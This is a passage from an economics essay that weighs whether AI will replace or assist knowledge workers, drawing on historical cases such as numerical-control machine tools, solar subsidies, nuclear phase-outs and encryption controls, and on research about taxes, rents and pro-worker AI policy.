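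Drago also hopes the market will favour tools that assist workers. He expects workers to pay for tools that keep them employable, much as the harms of fast food created customers for weight-loss drugs. Because workers far outnumber employers, he thinks makers of these tools could sell more, learn faster and cut costs, as solar panel makers did. He wants companies to start making the tools soon, because workers who have lost their incomes won't be able to buy them.

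This is the least convincing part of Drago's reply. The same general-purpose model can power both a handler's assistant and the agent that replaces her, so money spent on one also pays for improvements to the other. The insurer also decides whether to keep her job, so she can buy an excellent assistant and still be let go if the insurer finds it can run the assistant without her. Drago admits he can't guarantee his approach will work, and says Mechanize can't guarantee its own either.

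### What would a ban have to give up?

Barnett and colleagues argue that governments rarely manage to suppress a technology that people badly want. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but failed to curb the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues consider American controls on encryption in the 1990s a similar failure. They attribute the apparent success in suppressing nuclear power to its cheap substitutes, and in suppressing human cloning to the decades it would take to bring benefits.

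Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues have narrowed their claim from technologies in general to those that offer an overwhelming advantage. But narrowing the claim is reasonable if AI clearly offers such an advantage. A country that gave up AI altogether might fall far behind, but few people propose that. Barnett and colleagues set out to refute the idea that there is a choice between agents that replace people and tools that assist them. A country that allowed only the tools would give up only whatever advantage agents have over tools.

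By the essay's own reasoning, it is easy to restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Assisted workers are the substitute for agents. If a human check adds $1.50 to the cost of settling a claim, a law requiring the check would be cheap to keep, and every insurer in the country would bear the same cost. The premise about bans therefore applies to replacement only if agents do far better than assisted workers, and the essay gives little evidence for this beyond the room-cleaning example.

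A determinist can reply that the gap will grow. Where one result feeds into the next, as in scientific research or software development, a person who has to approve each step delays all the later ones, and the losses compound. In war, a few seconds may decide who survives. A country that kept people in charge of every decision in those fields could suffer badly. Settling claims for a burst pipe is different, because the delays don't compound and foreign insurers can't easily escape national rules. So the essay's argument may hold for only some kinds of cognitive labour, but Barnett and colleagues apply it to nearly all of them.

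Determinists' strongest historical case is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to limit their spread. But nobody has exploded one in war since 1945, so possession didn't lead to every possible use. Determinists can reasonably reply that countries use the weapons every day to deter their enemies.

### Could humanity learn to choose together?

All of this evidence comes from a world of rival states and firms, in which nobody could decide for everyone. Those conditions can change. Governments might become better at forecasting a technology's effects, agreeing on limits and checking that others respect them, perhaps with the help of AI. If so, the past would be a poor guide to how technology would develop.

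The determinist answers that such an agreement would have to include everyone capable of building the technology and last indefinitely. As computing gets cheaper, more people could break the agreement, while the reward for breaking it would stay large. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a thirty-year agreement. A better-coordinated humanity might also choose full automation anyway for the promised medical cures and material abundance, in which case the outcome Mechanize predicts would come about by choice.

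Even Barnett and colleagues allow for some choice about how fast automation happens. They argue that delay would be a mistake because automated research could extend billions of lives, and in doing so they assume that delay is possible.

The essay's argument also does not determine who would benefit. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett gave a roughly one in three chance that wages would crash below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. Mechanize has since argued that most people would still live well, because rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale through taxes and welfare programmes. Drago is less confident, and points to oil states whose rulers don't depend on their people's work and so neglect them. Mechanize's reassurance relies on voters and politicians continuing to choose to tax the owners of the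 machines.

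## Have societies changed the course of earlier technologies?

Societies have sometimes kept a technology out of use, delayed or hastened it, or favoured one version over another, although Mechanize's founders mostly cite bans that failed. These outcomes are distinct, since a country that can delay a technology may still be unable to refuse it permanently. The dispute over whether AI should assist workers or replace them is about which version to favour, and the best-known historical case of that kind concerns metal-cutting machines.

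### How machine tools came to be programmed in the office

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. In the 1940s, skilled machinists controlled them by hand. The historian David Noble's *Social choice in machine design* (1979) describes two ways of automating the job.

General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced identical parts. The method relied on the machinist's skill, so firms still needed a machinist for every new part.

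Numerical control moved that work to an office, where a programmer turned the engineering drawing into coordinates and then coded instructions for the machine. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated the first such machine in 1952.

By 1953 only one machine-tool builder had put its own money into numerical control, so the Air Force created a market for it. It paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 machines in its suppliers' factories, and it paid the suppliers to learn to use them. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on the technology. The Air Force also backed APT, a programming language that could describe complicated aircraft parts but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Firms that wanted military contracts had to use it. Noble argues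 that this held back simpler languages for a decade and put numerical control out of reach of most small workshops.

Noble thinks managers had another reason to prefer numerical control. Machinists who controlled the machines could slow them down to protect their piece rates, or to stretch out the work when they feared layoffs. General Electric's engineers began their automation project around the time machinists led the biggest strike in the company's history. One potential customer who saw record-playback said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." Years later, Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why the operators couldn't write the simpler programs themselves. After he answered their technical objections, one manager admitted that management didn't want the operators to write them.

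Noble concedes that numerical control was the better technology for aircraft parts. Some shapes required a machine to move along four or five axes, which neither record-playback nor a machinist working by hand could do. Numerical control also promised to save more on templates and clamps. For these reasons, the Air Force would have wanted it even if machinists had never gone on strike.

But record-playback was just as accurate on the parts it could make, to within a thousandth of an inch, and it needed no programmers or computers. Noble argues that it didn't survive even for ordinary jobs because manufacturers built what the Air Force would pay for and small firms never saw the alternative. That is plausible, but nobody marketed record-playback to small firms, so nobody knows how well it would have sold. His interviews show that some managers wanted control over the shop floor, but not how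 many would have bought the same machines without that motive.

Noble's critics also doubted that the machines had the effects he feared. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die systems company, wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in small job shops, where an experienced machinist still ran the whole process. The journalist James Fallows answered with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so the early bias of numerical control towards big firms had largely disappeared after thirty years.

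Even in large plants, managers got less control than they had hoped. Cutting tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, so a skilled worker had to stand by and intervene. Operators commonly slowed the machines to 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Practice also varied between plants with the same equipment. In the late 1970s General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, did not let operators edit programs, while operators at a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, routinely edited them. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired computer scientists to study the new systems and then negotiated a say in how employers introduced them. Noble says the arrangement was unusual even for Norway and depended on an exceptionally strong union.

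### Why an early lead can last

If record-playback could do ordinary jobs well, it is odd that a decade of military spending was enough to bury it. The economics of path dependence offers an explanation. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagines users who arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Each user's payoff is a personal preference plus a bonus for every earlier adopter, because a widely used technology tends to improve:

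- payoff from A = *a* + *r* × (number who have chosen A)
- payoff from B = *b* + *r* × (number who have chosen B)

Here *a* and *b* are how much the user values A and B themselves, and *r* is the bonus from each earlier adopter. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if A's lead in adopters exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*r*.

Suppose half of all users prefer A by 3 units, the other half prefer B by 3, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 1 to its value. One user who prefers B values A at 5 and B at 8 before counting earlier adopters. If nine people have already chosen A and six have chosen B, both options are worth 14 to her, so she may as well choose B. If a tenth person has chosen A, it is worth 15 to her and B is still worth 14, so she chooses A. Every later user who prefers B does the same, so A's lead can only grow, which Arthur calls lock-in.

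Until one side leads by more than 3, the lead goes up or down by one depending on who arrives next, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. With these numbers, the market locks in after 16 adopters on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. A subsidy's effect depends heavily on its timing. A payment of 2 units is enough to bring back people who prefer B when A leads by 4, but it has no effect when A leads by 20, because they then gain 17 units by choosing A.

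The worse technology can also win. In another of Arthur's examples, all users have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everyone chooses A, which is worth 19 after 90 adoptions, although B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that anyone who could see those numbers would have a reason to act on them. The owner of B could pay early users to adopt it and charge later users more. In Arthur's example, B's payoff is below A's initial payoff by 6 units for each of the first ten adopters and by 3 for each of the next ten, so a subsidy of about 90 units would be enough to get them to choose B. A hundred adopters would then receive roughly 1,750 units from B, compared with 1,450 from A. If nobody could have known that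 B was better, Liebowitz and Margolis consider the outcome unlucky but not a market failure. They think avoidable mistakes rarely last, because that would require people to know about the better option and nobody to find a way to profit from promoting it.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the famous examples. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale about two years before American shops had VHS, but VHS cassettes held longer recordings and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. An early lead evidently didn't protect Betamax from a rival that buyers liked better. Puffert, in *Path dependence*, considers railways a better example. Most of the world's track is 4 feet 8½ inches wide because George Stephenson copied the width from tramways for horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but a new line is worth more if it connects to the old ones.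 Puffert accepts that foresight and ownership can prevent lock-in, but replies that foresight is poorest for new technologies and that Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme leaves out who wins and loses.

Both points apply to machine tools. The Gisholt company owned one version of record-playback until Giddings and Lewis, a leading maker of numerical controls, bought the firm and shelved the system. Ownership protects a technology only if the owner earns more by selling it than by shelving it. The machinists who stood to gain from record-playback also weren't the ones buying the machines. A market that serves its buyers efficiently can still lead to a form of technology that is worse for the workers who use it.

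### How subsidies made solar power cheap

With solar panels, governments played the role of Liebowitz and Margolis's far-sighted owner. No manufacturer had enough reason to sell early panels at a loss, because its rivals would also benefit from what it learned about making them. Economists call this benefit to rivals an externality, a cost or benefit to others that a decision-maker ignores.

From 2000, German law guaranteed the owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour they generated, for 20 years. This was many times the wholesale price of electricity, and customers paid the difference through their bills. Japan, the United States and later China also supported solar power. The inflation-adjusted price of panels fell from about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to about 40 cents by 2019, dropping by roughly a fifth each time the world's total solar capacity doubled.

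The investment bank Lazard estimated in 2009 that electricity from a new American solar farm cost around $359 per megawatt-hour. By 2020 its estimate was $29 to $42, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by the research group AI Impacts. Lazard's range was $65 to $159 for coal and $129 to $198 for nuclear power. These figures leave out the cost of covering nights and cloudy weeks, but the fall in solar's cost is still very large.

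Germans gave up cheaper electricity from coal and gas, which they could have gone back to at any time. They kept paying for about two decades, partly because the law spread the cost thinly over millions of bills. Solar power might well have become cheap without their support, but probably much later. German industry didn't secure the gains, since Chinese firms ended up making most of the world's panels.

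### Cloning, nuclear power and encryption

Restraint is easy to overlook because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of possible cases, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and most of the 30 or more nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas admits that it is often hard to tell whether people abandoned a project out of caution or because it wouldn't have worked.

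**Human cloning** is the clearest case of a technology going unused. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many countries soon made it a crime to clone a person. Thirty years later there has been no confirmed birth of a human clone, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Britain banned that use but not the technique itself, and still allowed researchers to clone embryos for medical research under licence. But countries gave up little by banning the cloning of people, and the ban put them at no disadvantage to countries without one. Cloning would mainly have helped a small number of people who wanted a genetically related child and had no other way to have one, and most infertile couples could turn to IVF, donors or adoption.

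**Nuclear power** was much more expensive to refuse. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and it shut the last ones in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or about €35 to €95 per resident. Most of this was the cost of early deaths from air pollution, because fossil fuels replaced much of the lost output. Germany could bear the cost because it had substitutes in coal, gas and imported power. A factory runs equally well on electricity from any source, so the phase-out didn't leave German firms with an inferior product.

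Italy rejected nuclear power for longer. Its voters turned against it in 1987, after Chernobyl, and all four of its plants had closed by 1990. A later government tried to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011. The Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for a return only in September 2026 (nuclear-news, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026), and any new reactors are still years away. The Swiss parliament voted in June to lift its own ban, although Blackburn expected opponents to force a popular vote (*Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*, 2026). In November, Taiwanese voters chose to end the policy that had shut the island's last reactor only the year before (nuclear-news, *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy and reopen door to nuclear*, 2026).

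These reversals came through votes in parliaments and referendums that could have gone the other way, so they don't prove that nuclear power was bound to prevail, as a determinist might argue. None of these countries had lost a war or an export market to a rival that used nuclear power. Italy also went without it for almost four decades.

Some reactors closed because of cost rather than restraint. The United States is trying to revive three closed plants, partly to power data centres, and nuclear-news' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) notes that they had shut largely because their electricity was too expensive. But regulation and cost are hard to separate. AI Impacts estimates that American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and attributes the increase to stricter safety rules that sometimes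 changed during construction. Its later essay, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, adds that building fewer reactors gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. If so, nuclear power went through the reverse of what happened to solar, and a political decision to slow down contributed to high costs that came to seem inherent to the technology.

**Encryption** is where restraint failed fastest. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and generally limited the products companies could sell abroad to 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, but in 1997 a graduate student using a network of university computers found the right one in three and a half hours. The limit cost American firms foreign sales and left their customers' data poorly protected. Foreign companies offered stronger products, and a free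 program called PGP had been spreading over the internet since 1991. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

Mechanize's founders are right to count this as a failure, since the controls didn't keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. But the controls did affect the form encryption took. Many programs kept the weak option to communicate with older software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it. Arthur's model would predict something similar, because a standard stays useful as long as other people's equipment depends on it.

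### Does AI for cognitive work meet the same conditions?

Where restraint lasted, the people who refused a technology didn't fall far behind those who used it. Refusing AI without falling behind will be harder. AI Impacts points out that much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which no company can sell, and it expects firms to capture the value of AI more easily. If an insurer uses AI to settle claims at half the cost, it keeps the savings. Its managers would notice a ban immediately, whereas few Germans can tell that a relative died because a coal plant stayed open instead of a nuclear one.

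Nothing else does what AI does, so a country that gave it up entirely would sacrifice far more than Italy did. If it refused only full automation, it could still use AI-assisted workers instead.

Enforcement also differs between building AI and using it at work. An unauthorised reactor is hard to hide, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Companies also publish powerful models that anyone can download, so a ban on possessing them would face the same problem as the export controls on encryption. Rules about workplace use are easier to enforce because a regulator can ask an insurer who decided a claim, demand the records and fine the company if they are false, without having to control every copy of the software. Such rules are weaker where the work can cross a border, as electricity did when Germany closed its reactors.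 A company can send its bookkeeping abroad, but it can't as easily send work that the law reserves for locally licensed professionals.

Maas identifies other features that made some past technologies easier to abandon. Some needed many years of investment before they could earn any money, some were controlled by a single institution, and some repelled the public. He judges all of these features to be absent or weaker in the case of AI. The first is certainly absent, since companies already sell AI for thousands of ordinary tasks.

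Steering the form of AI looks more feasible than refusing it, but in both the machine-tool and solar cases, steering depended on a public body that spent heavily while the market was small. Governments once played that role in AI. The US Defense Department funded much of the early American research, and in the early 1990s it cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Maas suggests that early enthusiasm for symbolic AI, which relies on rules that people write, may have delayed neural networks by decades. If he is right, early choices have already shaped AI's development. Research on neural networks, the basis of today's systems, continued through an unfashionable period partly on public money, including funding from a Canadian research institute that began a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004.

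In The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment*, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm use this kind of history to argue against the idea that technology races ahead while law tries to catch up. They compare AI to a horse that governments bred and raised. But most of their evidence is national strategies, grants and tax breaks since 2017, five years after neural networks began winning image-recognition contests by wide margins. That governments have encouraged adoption undermines any claim that AI spread without political choices, but it doesn't show that they could now redirect it by spending differently. The US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for new AI institutes in May 2023, when AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, about 700 times as much.

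Governments have more influence as customers. Tax offices, hospitals and benefit agencies employ huge numbers of people in cognitive work, and they could insist on systems that leave their caseworkers in charge, much as the Air Force insisted on machines that could cut wing panels. The effect on other employers might be small, since the same AI model can assist staff or replace them. But everything built around the model would carry over to them, such as the software that shows a caseworker the evidence, the training she receives and the records of decisions she has corrected.

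## What decides whether AI replaces workers or assists them?

Most employers choose whatever costs them least, though a public agency can insist on software that leaves its caseworkers in charge. In the task-based model, a firm automates a task when a machine can produce the same output for less than it costs to employ a person. If a claims handler costs an insurer $40 an hour and reads five files in that time, the insurer will automate the reading once software can do it for less than $8 a file.

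In the imaginary insurance office, suppose that for every $100 the insurer now spends on handlers' time, software would cost:

- $20 for reading files
- $50 for checking cover
- $97 for estimating damage
- $110 for spotting fraud
- $150 for talking to customers

The insurer automates the first three tasks and leaves the others to its handlers. If the price of software halves, it will automate all five. If handlers' wages fall by 10%, it will go back to having people estimate damage. The software's costs depend on the technology, but wages, prices and taxes also affect the threshold.

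*Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) reviews what happens to workers when firms automate tasks. An insurer that automates some of its claims handling no longer pays handlers for those tasks, which is the displacement effect. Its costs also fall. If it then cuts its premiums, it may win customers and need more handlers for the remaining work, and customers will spend what they save on things that other people make. This productivity effect is larger when automation saves the insurer more money.

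Automating $100 worth of reading displaces as much paid work as automating $100 worth of damage estimates, but it saves $80 instead of $3. Economists call technology that displaces workers but saves little "so-so automation". It hurts workers because the productivity effect is too small to make up for the tasks they lose, so a mediocre machine can hurt them more than an excellent one. Supermarket self-checkouts are a common example. The Tax Foundation objects in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* that cashiers can do other productive work once they leave the till. That is a good objection if the other work pays about as well.

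Technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They think new tasks are the main reason automation hasn't driven workers' share of national income towards zero. In the United States, that share rose between 1900 and 1980. But the new tasks may not go to the people whose old tasks were automated. After 1980, automation hit factory and clerical workers especially hard, while much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs that required more education. AI might also learn some new tasks before many people can make a living from them.

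### How taxes move the threshold

Payroll and income taxes make a worker cost her employer more than she takes home. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates the effective American tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The higher figure includes the public benefits that people lose when they find work. The effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a 2017 tax reform, partly because Congress let firms deduct the cost of new equipment sooner.

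Without taxes, the insurer would keep handlers who cost $100 to spot fraud rather than buy software that costs $110. With a tax of 28% on labour and 5% on software, the handlers cost $128 and the software costs $115.50, so the insurer buys the software. It saves $12.50, but the work uses $10 more of the economy's resources, because the taxes only move money to the government. At these rates, the insurer would automate any task for which software costs less than about $122 per $100 of labour, before tax.

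A 2025 law widened the gap by permanently letting firms deduct the full cost of equipment and software immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the law cut the effective tax rate for corporations from 10.8% to 3.3% on equipment, from 20.2% to 1.8% on off-the-shelf software and from 13.3% to 1.8% on custom software. The research service uses its own model, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 5%.

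These cuts hardly move the threshold, because the effective rate on an investment is a share of the return it earns, not of its price, and most of the cost of using software comes from how quickly it loses its value. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law made software only 1.7% cheaper for corporations to use, which is about $2 on the insurer's $110. For the same reason, the tax on the software in the example should be much less than $5.50. The example also understates the tax on labour. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo measure that tax as a share of everything the employer pays, so at 28% an employer has to pay $139 for a handler to end up with $100. Correcting both errors makes the bias towards software larger, and nearly all of it comes from the tax on labour. A government that wanted insurers to keep their fraud investigators would therefore achieve more by cutting payroll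 taxes than by raising taxes on software.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that the best combination would be a tax of about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Compared with the system of the 2010s, it would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4%. But people would be better off by the equivalent of only 0.38% more consumption, because they would have less leisure when producing the extra output and the government would still have to raise revenue. The results depend on the assumption that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as weakly as the supply of labour. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cited estimates of capital's response that are roughly ten to twenty times as high. If those are right, a heavy tax on capital would reduce investment much more, and the best rate would be lower.

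### Do employers that automate cut jobs?

Studies of factories mostly find that employers hire more people after they automate. In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021) examined French manufacturers between 1995 and 2017. A firm with booming sales may buy machines and hire staff at the same time, so they needed to separate the effect of automation from that of growing sales. They looked at firms that imported their machines and tracked how productive each firm's foreign suppliers became, which shouldn't depend on how well the French firm was doing. When better suppliers led a firm to automate 10% more, its employment rose by about 4%. Its sales also rose, and they found no clear change in wages or in the share of sales that went to workers.

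*Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025) reports similar results for British plants between 2005 and 2023. It covers industrial robots and computer-controlled machine tools, which descend from the numerical control that David Noble wrote about. Plants that adopted either technology for the first time increased employment by 6% to 9% relative to other plants in the same industry. But when plants that already had the machine tools bought more of them, manufacturing workers became a smaller share of the staff. Displacement may therefore increase as firms learn to use a technology.

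A firm that automates can grow at the expense of its rivals. If an insurer automates first and cuts its premiums, it may hire more claims handlers while its rivals lose customers and lay off theirs. Restrepo points out that the task-based model predicts this growth at firms that automate, so it is weak evidence about total employment. The French data partly support him, because employment fell at the competitors of firms that automated. Employment in whole industries still rose, but the increase was statistically significant only where import competition was above average, probably because many of the lost jobs were abroad. In Britain, though, employment also rose at competing plants, which can't be explained by automating plants taking their customers.

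Studies of whole regions also disagree. Baksy and colleagues cite American research that found one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of local people in work by 0.4 percentage points, and a German study that used a similar method but found no loss.

There is also evidence against the idea that tax breaks for equipment lead firms to replace workers. Equitable Growth's *Recent working paper explores connection between capital investment and labor demand* describes a study of an American rule that let firms deduct most of the cost of equipment almost immediately. Between 2001 and 2011, the factories that benefited most employed 11.5% more production workers and 8.1% more other staff. Productivity didn't rise, and average earnings fell by 2.7%, apparently because the factories hired more young and less educated people, who tend to earn less. The tax break seems to have led factories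 to expand rather than replace workers with machines, and much of the equipment they bought may not have automated anything.

Many office employers have less room to expand than factories do. A factory that cuts its prices can take orders from all over the world, but an insurer that sells only in its own country is like the sheltered French industries, where automation had no clear effect on employment. A software company is better placed to keep its staff if it has a long list of projects that its customers couldn't afford before.

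### Why well-paid work attracts automation

Some people earn more than they could elsewhere because they have a strong union, a generous employer or knowledge that their firm can't easily replace. Economists call the difference a rent. Suppose the handler who estimates damage for $100 could earn only $85 in another job. (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also use a gap of 15%, the midpoint of most estimates of how much pay people permanently lose when they lose a job.) If the insurer automates the task for $97, it saves $3 and the handler loses $15. The software costs $97 but frees up work worth only $85 elsewhere, so the economy is $12 worse off. If the insurer had been paying her $85, it would have had no reason to buy the software.

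Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms tend to automate high-rent tasks in this way. If so, the best-paid workers in a group with similar skills should lose their tasks first, and pay within the group should become more equal. American data from 1980 to 2016 fit that prediction. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the increase in inequality between groups of workers to automation, and about a fifth of that to lost rents. Their estimates also imply that inefficient automation of this kind offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. That figure is surprisingly high, and it depends on estimates of what workers would have earned elsewhere, which nobody can observe directly.

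The data end before generative AI, but the incentive should apply to cognitive labour too. Lawyers, programmers and senior claims handlers are expensive, and some of their pay is probably rent. That rent isn't always worth protecting. If a lawyer earns more because licensing rules keep competitors out, her clients pay the extra and may gain a lot from a cheaper machine.

Managers may also want to weaken their employees' bargaining position. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest that firms on bad terms with a union may automate to depend less on its members. Noble thought managers automated machine tools for a similar reason. Firms with this motive would be reluctant to buy tools that made their staff more essential.

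### What AI developers are trying to build

Employers can choose only among the products that developers build. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, a goal it shares with several other leading companies, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson regard the pursuit of this goal as an ideology that has taken hold in AI research. They contrast it with the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider's hope in 1960 that people and computers would form a partnership that could think as no human brain ever had.

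In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned against the goal of human-like AI. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that the better machines become at imitating people, the more easily they can replace workers, who then lose economic and political bargaining power to those who control the machines. He calls this a trap because people without power have no means of improving their position. If machines instead help people do things they couldn't do before, he argues, people remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains.

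Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating humans is too modest a goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, the Greeks would have had pots and tunics without working, but nothing they didn't already know how to make. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from new goods and new abilities.

The best-known tests of AI at work, such as the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons, measure how well AI does tasks without human help. A developer whose model scored higher on both would learn little about whether the model made a claims handler better at her job.

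Developers have practical reasons to test models alone. They can repeat such tests cheaply, whereas the performance of a person with a model depends on the person. People and AI also don't always work well together. In research that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite, some combinations did better than either alone, but others did worse. And a model that can finish a long task alone will often be a better assistant too. The choice of benchmark may therefore affect the model itself less than the products that companies build around it.

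### Can governments favour AI that assists workers?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to promote "pro-worker AI", which makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They compare three imaginary products for aircraft maintenance. One gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the work, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. A third teaches them to service spacecraft.

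They consider only the spacecraft trainer unambiguously good for workers, because it prepares people for tasks that hardly anyone does yet. The diagnostic assistant makes mechanics more capable, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans. Similarly, once ride-hailing apms removed the need to know the streets, many more people could work as drivers, and the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

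Their real examples are more modest. Engineers at Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, reportedly take half as long to write maintenance reports with an AI tool that reads sensor data and drafts recommendations. A Chinese delivery platform added a tool that turns speech into text and back, so that couriers with hearing impairments could talk to customers. These couriers' reviews then caught up with those of other couriers. The couriers clearly benefited, but there are no data on what the Schneider tool did to wages, and a company that needs half the time for its reports might decide it needs fewer engineers.

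The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, objects that the definition contradicts itself. Expertise earns a high wage because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it to more people tends to reduce its value. Schools did this with literacy, which once brought large rewards to the few who had it, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Gans also thinks a technology's effects are too hard to predict for governments to promote one kind of technology over another. He says they should first identify a cost that the market ignores, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels.

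The arguments about taxes and rents meet Gans's standard because they explain why an employer can save money by automating even when that leaves the economy worse off. The label "pro-worker" doesn't meet it, and does little to help an official choose between two products.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make nine proposals. Governments would use their spending on health and education to favour tools that support staff, hire more AI experts, fund research on collaboration between people and AI, and award prizes for good designs. They would also tax labour and software more evenly, enforce competition law against dominant technology companies, give workers a say in how employers use AI, protect people whose work companies use to train it, and relax licensing rules so that a nurse with good software could do some of a doctor's work. This last change would probably be good for patients and nurses,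 but by the proposal's own logic it isn't clearly pro-worker, since doctors would face more competition.

Public spending is probably the strongest of these levers. American government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023. After a 2009 law introduced subsidies and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But officials only had to check whether a hospital had electronic records. It would be much harder to check whether an AI program assisted a hospital's nurses or was a step towards replacing them.

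Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's paper considers a special tax on automation. In his comment on the paper, the economist Lawrence Katz wrote that tax officials can tell a building from a piece of software, but two programs in the same category may have opposite effects on workers. Even the effect of a single technology can be unclear. Driverless lorries might put long-distance drivers out of work for a small saving, or make transport so cheap and fast that new markets and local delivery jobs appear. Firms would also relabel their purchases to lower their tax. Zwick noted that when the United States allowed faster deductions for equipment, consultants began helping companies reclassify parts of their buildings to qualify.

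AI makes this problem worse because one model can both assist and replace people. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, capture this in a model of a chief executive who can use AI either as a tool or as a coworker. They cite a survey in which 76% of executives saw AI agents more as coworkers. A simplified version of their model also works for a claims handler. Suppose cases range in difficulty from 0 to 1:

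- With AI as a tool, she can solve cases up to difficulty *α* × *z*, where *z* is her own knowledge and *α* is how much the AI extends it.
- The AI alone can solve cases up to difficulty *m*.

If *z* is 0.5, *α* is 1.4 and *m* is 0.6, she can solve cases up to 0.7 with the AI's help, so the insurer has a reason to keep her. Then the developer releases a version that raises *α* to 1.5 and *m* to 0.8. She can now solve cases up to 0.75, but the AI can solve harder ones without her. If an official had correctly approved the earlier version as an assistant, that judgment would no longer hold after this routine update.

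Katz's alternative is to subsidise the wages of workers threatened by automation, or to train them to work with the new technology. A wage subsidy would make a claims handler cheaper relative to any software, without officials having to decide what the software was for.

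## What do chief executives gain by replacing knowledge workers?

Wages, taxes and software prices determine what a firm saves by automating a task, but the chief executive who makes the decision also has personal gains and losses. If an insurer saves money by dismissing claims handlers, its chief executive receives a small fraction of the saving through her shares. She may also earn a bonus, keep a job she was afraid of losing, or gain more control over how the office works. Some of these rewards could come even if the insurer saved nothing.

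If replacing knowledge workers is so profitable that any competent successor would do it, a chief executive's motives make little difference. But if executives with different pay or training treat staff differently at otherwise similar firms, the outcome depends partly on the boards and shareholders who choose and pay them.

### What job cuts are worth to a shareholder

Since the 1980s, American chief executives have received a growing part of their income as shares or share options, which are worth more when the share price rises.

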